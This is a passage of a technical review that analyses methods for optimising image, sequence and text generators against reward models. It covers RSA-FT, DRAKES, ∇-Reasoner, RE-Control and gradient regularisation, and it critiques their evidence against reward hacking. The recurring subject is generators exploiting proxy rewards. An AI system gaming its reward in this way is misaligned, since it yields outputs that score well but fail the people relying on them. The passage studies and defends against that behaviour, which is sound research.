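Kim and Sim present RSA-FT as analogous to randomised smoothing, a way of making a finished classifier more robust. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input and returns the class that the original classifier chooses most often. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proves that this choice cannot change within a distance

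$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where σ is the width of the noise, $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities of the most common class and the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

RSA-FT has no comparable guarantee, because taking a minimum does not smooth a function as averaging does. Suppose a reward jumps from 0 to 1 at $x=1$. Gaussian smoothing turns the jump into a ramp, but taking the minimum within a radius of 0.1 only moves the jump to $x=1.1$. If the reward is already smooth, Gaussian smoothing adds approximately $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the second derivatives, which lowers narrow peaks. RSA-FT's one-step version instead subtracts a multiple of the slope.

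On the ripple proxy, gradient ascent from $x=3$ using RSA-FT's one-step gradient with ρ = 0.005 stops within 0.001 of its starting point, because the step lands on a different part of the ripple without averaging over it. With Gaussian smoothing of the same width, the ascent reaches the best output. Kim and Sim acknowledge that averaging might be more robust and say they chose the one-step minimum for efficiency.

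The analogy with randomised smoothing also makes the lack of retraining sound more promising than it is. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) explains that the guarantee depends on the original classifier's accuracy on noisy inputs, so the most intuitive approach is to train that classifier with Gaussian noise. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes later work that added adversarial training. Even a valid guarantee establishes only that the answer is stable, and a stable answer can still be wrong.

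### Sharpness and preference during one kind of training

To test their hypothesis, Kim and Sim fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DRaFT to raise its HPSv2 score. During training, they measured sharpness ($S_1$) and used two other reward models, PickScore and ImageReward, as stand-ins for human preference. Sharpness correlated negatively with both PickScore (−0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669). They conclude that sharper reward landscapes generalise worse to human preference.

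Training time could explain both correlations. Suppose sharpness rises steadily during training while the PickScore falls, and these trends account for 80% of the variation in each. The correlation would be −0.8 even if the remaining variation were unrelated. The generator may be moving away from the reward model's training images, toward images where the model's scores are both steeper and less accurate. Reducing the steepness would not necessarily make those scores more accurate.

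Comparing images from a single checkpoint would avoid this problem. If the hypothesis is right, people should prefer the flatter of two images with equal HPSv2 scores. Kim and Sim also say in a footnote that they used a one-step version of $S_1$ because it correlated best with generalisation, which makes the reported correlations somewhat less impressive.

The stand-in judges, PickScore and ImageReward, have their own weaknesses. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes both as Bradley–Terry models. PickScore is built on CLIP, as HPSv2 is, and was trained on about 500,000 pairwise judgements by users of a public website. ImageReward uses a different image-text network, BLIP, and was trained on about 137,000 expert-annotated rankings. ImageReward is probably the more independent check, and it correlates less strongly with sharpness than PickScore does.

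*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) also found that, in image inpainting, PickScore favoured dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours, unlike HPSv2. A generator trained on HPSv2 could therefore lose PickScore points by making brighter pictures that many people like just as much. The judges might also reward the same flaws as the proxy, since *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) suggests that HPSv2 and many other reward models share biases.

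### Scores with and without flattening

The main experiments added RSA-FT to existing reward backpropagation methods and trained every generator on HPSv2. One of these, DRTune, computes gradients at only a tenth of the sampling steps and, like ReFL, scores a one-step prediction of the clean image. The table gives scores on the HPSv2 test prompts without and with RSA-FT.

| Generator | Method | HPSv2.1 (proxy) | PickScore | ImageReward |
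|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| | DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| | ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| | DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |
| SDXL | none | 28.92 | 22.56 | 0.921 |
| | ReFL | 31.21 → 32.66 | 22.66 → 23.08 | 1.039 → 1.111 |
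| | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.095 → 1.208 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | none | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| | ReFL | 31.22 → 31.43 | 22.37 → 22.41 | 1.151 → 1.168 |
| | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.162 → 1.212 |

Some of the published figures conflict. The paper's main table lists an ImageReward of 1.452 for DRTune with RSA-FT on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but the text and appendix list 0.903. For ReFL, the main table lists 0.903 and the appendix 0.932. The table above uses the appendix values. The HPSv2.1 and ImageReward gains printed beside the Stable Diffusion 3 scores are the same as those for SDXL. For ReFL, the printed HPSv2.1 gain is 1.45, but the scores differ by only 0.21.

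RSA-FT improved every score in the table, including the proxy reward. This isn't quite what one would expect from a defence against reward hacking, which usually gives up some proxy reward to protect quality. There was also little obvious hacking to prevent. Without RSA-FT, all eight fine-tuned generators had a higher ImageReward than the original model, and five had a higher PickScore. In the other three, PickScore fell by 0.03 to 0.34.

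RSA-FT may partly work by making optimisation more effective. AlignProp gained by far the most from RSA-FT, and without it had barely raised its training reward. Backpropagation through many sampling steps can produce exploding gradients, so the run without RSA-FT may have trained badly. DRaFT-LV also did much worse here than ReFL, although Clark and colleagues had found it slightly better. ReFL without RSA-FT outscored both AlignProp and DRaFT-LV with RSA-FT on all three measures, so the choice of training method mattered more than flattening did.

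The extra computation could also contribute. RSA-FT generates each image and backpropagates through it twice, once to find the perturbations and once to compute the update. Kim and Sim gave each method its usual number of updates, so the RSA-FT versions used roughly twice as much computation.

Dividing the rise in PickScore by the rise in HPSv2.1, both measured from the original model, roughly allows for the higher proxy reward of the models trained with RSA-FT. For ReFL on SDXL, this ratio is 0.04 without RSA-FT and 0.14 with it, which supports the method. For DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the ratio is 0.12 without RSA-FT and 0.11 with it.

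On Stable Diffusion 3 the improvements are very small. If the PickScores are on the model's usual Bradley–Terry scale, ReFL's gain of 0.04 corresponds to a 51% chance of winning a comparison. PickScore may also not be sensitive enough to distinguish between generators this good. *CAST* (2026) used it to score 307,772 images from four strong generators, and their average rescaled scores ranged only from 0.887 to 0.907.

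RSA-FT had mixed effects on drift from the original model. Kim and Sim measured the FID between each fine-tuned generator's images and the original's, where a lower value means less drift. Adding RSA-FT reduced the FID from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but raised it from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune.

### Which perturbation helps, and what people preferred

The appendix reports separate tests of each perturbation on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows HPSv2.1 scores. Its AlignProp baseline differs slightly from the one in the main results.

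| Method | Neither | Image only | Weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 27.30 | 27.83 | 28.28 |
| AlignProp | 25.12 | 30.98 | 31.56 | 32.02 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.67 | 35.77 | 35.81 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.09 | 34.81 | 35.57 |

With DRTune, perturbing only the weights lowered HPSv2.1, and either perturbation alone lowered the PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, contrary to Kim and Sim's claim that each perturbation consistently improves all the measures. With AlignProp and ReFL, either perturbation alone gives most of the gain from using both, so their effects seem to overlap, although Kim and Sim call them synergistic.

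Oddly, the tiny image perturbation raised AlignProp's score by almost six points, nearly as much as the weight perturbation did. One explanation would be that both mainly corrected a training run that had gone badly. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help test this, but the tables give one score per setting and no spread. Kim and Sim also compared values of ρ using the test prompts. With DRTune on Stable Diffusion 3, changing ρ for the image perturbation changed the HPSv2.1 score by up to 0.3, while the full method raised it by 0.55.

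*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* reports the most direct evidence, a study in which 17 annotators compared images from ReFL and DRTune with and without RSA-FT, on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Across the four comparisons, they preferred the RSA-FT images 57–65% of the time for visual quality and 57–68% for matching the prompt. All eight results favour RSA-FT, which is encouraging, but the votes of one annotator are not independent. If each person counted only once, a split of 11 to 6 (65%) or better would happen by chance about one time in six. Kim and Sim say the study is too small for definitive conclusions, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

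None of these comparisons holds the proxy reward fixed, which can change the result. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but that generators trained with and without it showed similar hacking once they reached comparable rewards. RSA-FT needs the same test, to see whether people still prefer its images when models trained with and without it have the same HPSv2 score.

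### Smoothing by comparing nearby images

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which averages the reward over nearby images and needs no derivative of the reward model. The method generates two images from the same initial noise, adding a little randomness during sampling so that details differ. It then scores both, multiplies the difference between the images by the difference in reward, and trains the model so that every sampling step moves towards the better image.

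Their appendix analyses a simplified version. Suppose Gaussian noise of width σ perturbs an intermediate image, and the rest of the sampling process has derivative $J$. The finished image then moves by approximately $J\epsilon$. Averaging the product of the image difference $\Delta x$ and the reward difference $\Delta R$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta R\,\Delta x] \approx \sigma^2 JJ^\top\,\nabla\tilde R(x),$$

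where $\tilde R$ is now the reward averaged over Gaussian noise with covariance $\sigma^2JJ^\top$. This is Gaussian smoothing, but mainly in the directions in which the sampler's images vary. It also works for rewards with jumps.

McAllister and colleagues warn that a reward model's raw derivatives can point towards reward hacking. However, one of their own ablations found little harm from using them. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore combined with a vision-language model's judgement of whether the image matched the prompt. A separate benchmark of prompt matching gave these results:

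| Source of the update | After 200 epochs | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between two images | 82.13 | 84.25 |
| True reward gradient, applied directly to every step | 81.47 | 83.73 |
| True reward gradient, backpropagated through sampling | 66.69 | 68.78 |

Replacing the smoothed estimate with the true gradient lowered the benchmark score by about half a point, and backpropagating the same gradient through the sampler lowered it by about 15 more. In this experiment, the long chain of sampling steps reduced the score far more than any roughness in the reward surface did. However, the benchmark doesn't measure visual artefacts, and HPSv2 may have a rougher surface than this combination of rewards.

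This method also outperformed Flow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose best score on the same benchmark was 79.56. After long training, Flow-GRPO sometimes produced grid-like artefacts, which McAllister and colleagues never saw with their own method. They attribute the artefacts to noisy updates that let the generator drift in ways that barely affect the reward. Despite its less noisy updates, their method lost about as much diversity as Flow-GRPO at equal reward.

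Since the method needs only a comparison between two images, a person can replace the reward model. One of the researchers judged 3,200 pairs in about four hours, and the sample images changed visibly over 50 rounds of training. Human judging avoids the errors of a learned reward model, although one person's taste is a narrow basis for training.

### Changing the reward model itself

Other developers do retrain the reward model. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one trained on about 5 million human votes, with random changes to the images' brightness, contrast and saturation, and Gaussian noise added to their pixels. This takes much less compute than adversarial training, so Kim and Sim had an option besides keeping a fragile reward model or training one with an impractical amount of compute. The colour changes should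 also discourage a broad preference for saturated images, which a minimum over a small radius can't remove. The developers still added a separate penalty for reward hacking they had observed.

Better data or a stronger network may also help. *HPSv3* (2025) used the same policy-gradient method to train generators on four preference models and reports less reward hacking with its own model, HPSv3, than with ImageReward, PickScore or HPSv2. *Arena-T2I Hard* notes that HPSv3 uses a larger vision-language model and about a million comparisons from a wider range of generators. In the inpainting experiments of *Follow-Your-Preference++*, an ensemble of reward models was harder to hack, probably because the models' different biases partly cancelled. An ensemble can correct a broad error that flattening would leave in place, but only if its members don't all share that error.

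## Bringing reward gradients to text and other discrete outputs

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An optimiser can't make one token slightly more like another the way it can make a pixel slightly brighter. DNA, with its four letters, and proteins, with their 20 common amino acids, are also discrete.

A reward model for text is still differentiable with respect to its token embeddings. A token's embedding is a weight matrix multiplied by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's position and 0 everywhere else. The same multiplication works for a mixture of half "cat" and half "dog", so the reward model will score the mixture and provide a gradient at that point. But no text can contain such a mixture, so nobody can have compared it with another output.

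### An optimum that is not a token

Suppose an output is a single token, A, B or C. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be their shares in a mixture, with $a+b+c=1$, and suppose the reward model computes

$$r = a + 6bc.$$

Suppose a reward model correctly scores token A at 1 and tokens B and C at 0, but its highest-scoring mixture is half B and half C, at 1.5. Rounding that mixture to either token gives a score of 0. Gradient ascent from an equal mixture of all three tokens moves toward the B and C mixture from the first step, because the slope is 2 for B and for C but only 1 for A.

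This reward is β-smooth with β = 6, so roughness isn't the problem. More data wouldn't help, because people can only compare the three real tokens.

Sampling a token avoids the problem. If token A earns a reward of 1, B and C earn 0, and the generator picks A with probability $a$, its expected reward is $a$, which is highest when it always picks A. A policy gradient follows this expected reward but is noisy, so some researchers accept a little bias to use a pathwise gradient instead.

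### Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients

A pathwise gradient needs a recipe that turns noise into a sample. For tokens with probabilities $\pi_i$, the Gumbel-max trick draws a number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each token, computes $g_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$ and picks the token with the largest $\log\pi_i+g_i$. This gives every token the right probability, but the choice still jumps from one token to another. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces the choice with a softmax:

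$$y_i = \frac{e^{(\log\pi_i+g_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(\log\pi_j+g_j)/\tau}}.$$

At a low temperature τ, $y$ is nearly one-hot. At a high temperature, it approaches an equal mixture of all the tokens.

The three-token example shows the bias. If the generator picks B or C with equal probability, its true expected reward is 0. With τ = 1, the average relaxed reward is 1, as high as the reward for always picking A. With τ = 0.1, it falls to about 0.15. Lowering τ further reduces this bias but makes the gradient noisier. At τ = 0.01, only 2.3% of samples contain at least 1% of both B and C, and nearly all of the gradient comes from those samples. The steep logistic curve caused the same problem for pathwise gradients. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) says only that one "might hope" the relaxed gradient will approximate the true one.

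The straight-through estimator scores a real token but borrows the derivative of the mixture. If $z$ is the vector of logits, the raw scores that a softmax turns into probabilities, the estimator uses

$$y = \text{onehot}(\arg\max z) + \text{softmax}(z/\tau) - \text{sg}\big[\text{softmax}(z/\tau)\big],$$

where sg tells the software to treat its argument as a constant when differentiating. The last two terms cancel in value, leaving a one-hot vector, but only one of them contributes a derivative. Adding Gumbel noise to $z$ makes the chosen token a random sample.

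This makes the score correct, but the slope can still be wrong. At token B in the example, the slope is 6 for C and 1 for A, although C is worth nothing. At token C, the slope favours B by the same amount. If B starts slightly ahead of the other two, an optimiser taking small steps alternates between B and C while the probability of A keeps falling.

### DRAKES: DNA and protein design

Despite this bias, relaxed gradients can work well. Wang, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization*, used them to fine-tune generators of DNA and protein sequences with a method called DRAKES. These generators are discrete diffusion models, which start with every position masked and gradually replace the masks with letters. DRAKES replaces each random choice of letter with a Gumbel-softmax mixture and passes the mixture to the next step. It then backpropagates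 the final reward through the steps to the generator's weights. Like DRaFT, it usually backpropagates through only the later steps. (The published pseudocode adds the Gumbel noise to the probabilities instead of their logarithms, which would sample letters at the wrong rates and may be a misprint.)

The objective subtracts a KL penalty, with weight α, for changing how the generator fills in the sequence. If $Q_{x,y}$ is the rate at which the generator switches from sequence $x$ to sequence $y$, the penalty is

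$$\mathbb{E}\int_0^T \sum_{y\ne x_t}\Big[Q^{\text{pre}}_{x_t,y}-Q^{\theta}_{x_t,y}+Q^{\theta}_{x_t,y}\log\frac{Q^{\theta}_{x_t,y}}{Q^{\text{pre}}_{x_t,y}}\Big]dt,$$

where "pre" marks the original generator. Each term is zero if the rates are equal. Doubling a rate from 1 to 2 costs about 0.39 per unit of time. Wang, Uehara and colleagues prove that the best generator under this objective produces a sequence $x$ with probability proportional to $p^{\text{pre}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\alpha}$. A sequence that the original generator would never produce therefore stays impossible, however high its reward. The proof covers the exact objective, whereas DRAKES optimises a relaxed version of it.

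The DNA task was to design enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise gene activity. The data came from about 700,000 sequences of 200 letters, tested in human cells. The researchers split the data by chromosome and trained two reward models, one for fine-tuning and the other for evaluation. As a more independent check, they used a classifier that predicts whether a sequence is accessible inside the cell, as active enhancers should be, and that was trained on a different kind of measurement. They also measured how closely the frequencies of three-letter patterns in the designed sequences matched those in the most active natural ones.

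| Method | Predicted activity | Predicted accessible | Pattern correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.17 | 1.5% | −0.061 |
| Classifier guidance | 3.30 | 0.0% | −0.065 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 5.04 | 92.1% | 0.746 |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 6.44 | 82.5% | 0.307 |
| DRAKES | 5.61 | 92.5% | 0.887 |

The activity scores come from the evaluation reward model, which the optimiser never used. This model still gave the version without a KL penalty a higher score, although that version did worse on the other two measures. A developer who relied on the evaluation model would therefore have chosen the worse generator. Wang, Uehara and colleagues attribute the higher score to similar regions within the chromosomes, which left the two halves of the data much alike. The two reward models also have the same architecture.

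Classifier guidance raised predicted activity to 3.30 but produced no DNA that looked accessible. Classifier-free guidance, which learns from labelled sequences and needs no reward gradient, was almost level with DRAKES on accessibility.

In the protein task, the generator had to propose amino-acid sequences that would fold into a given shape, and the reward was predicted stability. A separate network then predicted how each sequence would fold.

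| Method | Predicted stable | Predicted to fold correctly | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 36.6% | 90.9% | 34.4% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 68.5% | 93.8% | 63.6% |
| DRAKES without KL penalty | 100.0% | 34.1% | 34.1% |
| DRAKES | 86.4% | 91.8% | 78.6% |

Without the penalty, every sequence was predicted to be stable, but two thirds were predicted to fold into the wrong shape. The reward model takes the intended shape as an input, so it probably had little information about whether a sequence would fold into a different one. Smoothing the reward wouldn't add that information.

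The KL penalty led to different sequences with almost the same median predicted stability (1.095 with the penalty, 1.108 without), so it did more than slow the optimiser down. A KL penalty helped less in the image experiment, where generators trained with and without one showed similar hacking at comparable rewards.

Sequential Monte Carlo uses the reward without differentiating it, by generating many partial sequences and copying the promising ones. DRAKES clearly outperformed it in these experiments. However, neither table includes a policy gradient method, and all the evidence is computational because Wang, Uehara and colleagues left laboratory tests for future work.

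### Improving one answer at a time

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that developers usually train language models with policy gradients. One likely reason is that an answer can contain thousands of tokens, each depending on the ones before it, so backpropagation would have to pass through an even longer chain than the 50 steps that caused problems for DRaFT. Recent methods mostly use the reward gradient to improve a single answer without changing the model's weights.

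Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, start with a draft answer and adjust the logits $z$ of all its tokens at once:

$$z \leftarrow z + \eta\,\nabla_z\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)+\alpha\,r(x,z)\big]+\epsilon.$$

The first term in the brackets keeps the text likely under the original language model, and ε is Gaussian noise. The gradient comes from a straight-through estimator. The paper reports relative improvements of up to 77.51% over the next-best method on a set of harmful requests and up to 16.36% on competition mathematics.

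Its results for simpler methods show that the reward score can be a poor measure of safety. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, sampling 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward gave an average reward of −7.16, and 43.9% of the answers were harmful. A method that searches for high-reward text a chunk at a time had a lower average reward, −8.24, but only 24.8% of its answers were harmful. Going from 32 samples to 64 raised the reward by 0.91 without reducing harm.

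*∇-Reasoner* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar gradient with trial and error. The language model writes a complete answer, and gradient steps adjust the logits to increase both the reward and the answer's likelihood. The method then samples a new first token from the adjusted logits. If the new token differs from the old one, the language model writes a new continuation, and the method keeps the new token only if the full answer has a higher reward. It then moves to the next token. A misleading gradient can therefore waste computation, but it can't directly replace an answer with one that the reward model scores lower.

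The paper compares ∇-Reasoner with the policy-gradient method GRPO on four sets of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of Qwen-2.5-7B's answers that were correct.

| Method | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 43.8 | 33.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Most common of 8 answers | 69.8 | 49.4 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| Highest reward of 8 answers | 70.2 | 50.1 | 22.5 | 13.3 |
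| GRPO | 70.8 | 52.8 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| ∇-Reasoner | 71.0 | 51.5 | 23.3 | 15.0 |

∇-Reasoner and GRPO performed about equally well, with each ahead on two of the four test sets. This doesn't show which kind of gradient is better, because GRPO uses its computation for training, on 35,000 examples, whereas ∇-Reasoner runs a new search for every question. ∇-Reasoner's gain over picking the best of eight answers is also small. On MATH-500, it solved four more problems out of 500.

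∇-Reasoner provides better evidence that the gradient carries useful information. When the method tried a new token, the resulting answer failed to improve the reward 29–40% of the time, compared with about 66% for repeated sampling without the gradient. However, these rates only measure improvement on the proxy reward.

The claimed saving of up to 40.2% in model calls also needs some care, because processing a whole answer in parallel counts as one call, the same as generating a single token. The two can take similar time on ideal hardware, but processing the whole answer requires far more arithmetic.

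Wang, Cai and colleagues also prove that following the gradient with added noise can produce samples from the optimum of KL-penalised training. The proof assumes that the language model and reward are defined over a continuous space, where the 50–50 mixture of B and C in the three-token example would be a valid answer. A more practical limitation, which policy gradients don't share, is that the reward model must use the same token list as the language model, because the gradient is expressed in terms of that list.

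Other methods adjust a model's internal vectors but still avoid differentiating the reward, which may have no usable gradient even though the vectors are continuous. *Seek in the Dark* (2025) introduced LatentSeek, which scores the finished answer and adjusts the vectors from which the model predicts its tokens. The update is a policy gradient that passes through the probabilities of the decoded tokens, as *GradCuit* (2026) explains. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) rewards a model for confidence in its own output and also uses a policy gradient, because it treats that reward as non-differentiable with respect to the vectors it adjusts.

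### Steering a language model's hidden states

RE-Control gets a usable gradient by training another network to predict the reward. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a small two- or three-layer value function $V$ on a language model's hidden states. The training target is the reward model's score at the end of an answer and $V$'s own prediction for the next state at every earlier token. $V$ therefore learns to estimate the final reward from an unfinished answer.

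Before each new token, the method adds a correction $u$ to the hidden state $s$ and improves it by gradient ascent:

$$u \leftarrow u + \alpha\,\nabla_s V(s+u).$$

The language model then samples a token as usual. Hidden states are continuous, so the edited state needs no rounding, and the value function never scores a mixture of tokens. But an edited state may be unlike any that real text produces, and the value function was not trained on such states. Kong and colleagues therefore limit the size and number of steps to keep the correction small.

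*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) compared RE-Control with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. It tested both methods with two language models on two datasets of human preferences, and GPT-5.1 judged how often each method's answers beat the ones that people had preferred. DPO had the higher win rate in all four cases, by 2.7 to 7.9 percentage points. The largest gap was for Vicuna-7B on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, even though RE-Control's answers had a higher average reward (−5.408 against −5.591). DPO isn't a policy gradient method, so this comparison with policy gradients is only indirect.

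Ashrafi and colleagues tried to improve the value function by training it to score preferred answers above rejected ones. On the same model and dataset, this alone raised the average reward to −5.358 but lowered the win rate with all three AI judges. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest reward hacking as one explanation for such drops. Adding a second term, which keeps the value of a generated answer close to that of the preferred one, raised the reward to −5.288 and brought all three win rates slightly above RE-Control's.

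Larger edits eventually lowered even the reward model's score. With the other language model, Hermes-3, the average reward was highest at a step size of about 0.5 and 100 steps, then fell as either increased. The value function only approximates the reward model, so the optimiser can exploit the value function's errors before it gets far enough to exploit the reward model itself.

### How abruptly a transformer's score can change

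Most reward models for text are transformers, whose attention layers let each token's vector draw on the others. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. In a simple version, each token is a single number, and the output for token $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_j \frac{e^{x_i x_j}}{\sum_k e^{x_i x_k}}\,x_j.$$

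Suppose there are three tokens with values $-c$, 0 and $c$. The middle token weights all three equally, so its output is 0. A small change in its value changes its output by about $(2c^2+1)/3$ times as much. This factor is 1 for $c=1$, 67 for $c=10$ and 6,667 for $c=100$, and it keeps growing with $c$, so no single constant can bound it for every input.

Real text keeps the inputs bounded because a finite vocabulary has a finite set of embeddings. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) makes this point and cites a finite bound for attention on such inputs. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), these bounds grow with the length of the text and the size of its vectors. Developers can also replace dot-product attention with a variant from Kim and colleagues, described in *On the Regularity of Attention* (2021), which weights tokens by the distance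 between their vectors and has a finite Lipschitz constant even for unbounded inputs.

A small constant isn't always desirable, though. Adding "not" to a safety instruction changes one word but reverses the meaning, so a good reward model's score should change sharply. The score shouldn't change sharply when only the wording changes.

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models still identify the better of two answers after changes that should not affect which is better. They applied 28 kinds of change, including paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and misleading comments in computer code. All ten leading reward models in the study lost accuracy. In one case, swapping the formats that two mathematical answers used for their results cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Some changes barely affected the rankings but altered the scores drastically,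 which Wu and colleagues warn could make reinforcement learning unstable. They chose the changes without targeting any particular model, and expect automated searches for text that a reward model misjudges to do more damage.

Their remedy was to train a reward model on each answer $y$ together with a paraphrase $\tilde y$, minimising

$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2,$$

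where $s$ is the human score and α = 10. The second term penalises abrupt changes between texts with the same meaning, without requiring small changes between texts that merely look alike. The table gives ranking accuracy before and after the changes, with and without this term.

| Type of prompt | Ordinary training | With paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
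| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The new term improved accuracy on the altered text in three of the four categories, but it lowered accuracy on the original text in all of them. Except on safety prompts, it reduced the drop in accuracy by fewer percentage points for paraphrases than for other kinds of change. On reasoning prompts, the drop caused by paraphrasing alone grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points.

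Wu and colleagues then used both reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, and to fine-tune a language model on answers chosen this way. The more robust reward model led to better outputs, which won up to 59% of comparisons. However, Llama-3-70B-Instruct both wrote the paraphrases used in training and judged the results, so some of this advantage may reflect preferences shared by the reward model and the judge. Both methods use only the reward's value, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on paraphrases gives a better gradient.

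## Favouring flat optima when training language models

Language models usually learn from policy gradients, so a steep slope in the reward model can't directly distort their training. But the expected reward is also a function of the language model's weights, and that function has sharp and flat peaks too. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak, and they use a method called gradient regularisation to steer training towards flatter ones.

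### A penalty on the policy gradient

If θ stands for the language model's weights and $J(\theta)$ for its expected proxy reward, gradient regularisation maximises

$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2.$$

RSA-FT also penalises steepness with respect to the weights of an image generator, but it has to differentiate the reward model. The language-model training described here uses only policy gradients, so the reward need not be differentiable and can be a fixed rule or the output of another language model.

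Like RSA-FT, the method uses a second gradient in place of second derivatives. It computes $g = \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$, moves the weights slightly downhill to $\theta' = \theta - \epsilon g$, computes the gradient $g'$ there, restores the original weights and updates them along

$$g + \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon}\,(g' - g).$$

For small ε, $g'-g$ is about $-\epsilon Hg$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. The update is therefore about $g-\gamma Hg$, which is the gradient of an objective equal to $J$ minus half the penalty above. The factor of two makes no practical difference, because γ is adjustable. In the mathematics experiments, γ and ε are both 0.001, so $g$ cancels and the update is $g'$. This is sharpness-aware minimisation, except that the shift is proportional to the gradient instead of having a fixed length.

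The extra gradient adds little to training time. In one experiment, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per update on average, while the update itself took 0.15 seconds with gradient regularisation and 0.06 without. Part of the reason is that the method reuses the same answers for $g'$, although the shifted model would generate slightly different ones.

As with RSA-FT, the penalty vanishes at the exact top of a peak, so it can only affect training away from the top. Near a peak of the form $-h\theta^2/2$, the squared gradient at distance $d$ from the top is $h^2d^2$, so a peak with ten times the curvature has a hundred times the penalty at the same distance. Training takes noisy steps and never settles exactly on the top, so the penalty favours flatter peaks.

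### From flat weights to an accurate reward

Ackermann and colleagues link a flat peak in the weights to the accuracy of the reward by reasoning first from the weights to the outputs, and then from the outputs to the proxy's errors.

The link between weights and outputs builds on *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025), a study of simulated robots. Changing a robot controller's weights changes its actions, so if small changes to the weights hardly lower the reward, small changes to the actions shouldn't either. In one illustration, an ordinary controller steered through a narrow gap between two obstacles, while one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation took a safer route around them.

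The derivative of the average action with respect to the weights, $A$, determines how flatness in weight space carries over to the space of actions. If the reward is flat within a distance $E$ in weight space, it is guaranteed to be flat in action space only within about $E$ times the smallest factor by which $A$ stretches any direction. Both papers instead state that the reward is flat in action space within a distance of at most $\|A\|E$, an upper limit that does not guarantee any flatness. If $A$ stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.1, then $E = 0.01$ guarantees a distance of only 0.001, whereas the published limit is 0.1.

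The robot experiments still support the link. When Lee and Yoon added noise to the actions of a simulated running robot, the ordinary controller's return fell from 4,758 to 1,469, and the flatter controller's fell from 6,523 to 4,949. But both controllers trained on the correct reward, so this shows only that the behaviour withstands disturbances. The closest test of whether flatness protects against a wrong reward added random noise to the reward during training. On the same robot, this reduced the flatter controller's return by 8% and the ordinary one's by 23%. However, reward hacking depends on errors that favour particular exploits, which noise that averages to zero doesn't do.

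Ackermann and colleagues next assume that the proxy is β-smooth and that outputs vary around their average by Gaussian noise $Z$. If the expected reward falls by at most $\hat L$ within a distance $D$ of the average output, the proxy's slope there is at most

$$\frac{\hat L}{D} + \frac{\beta D}{2} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

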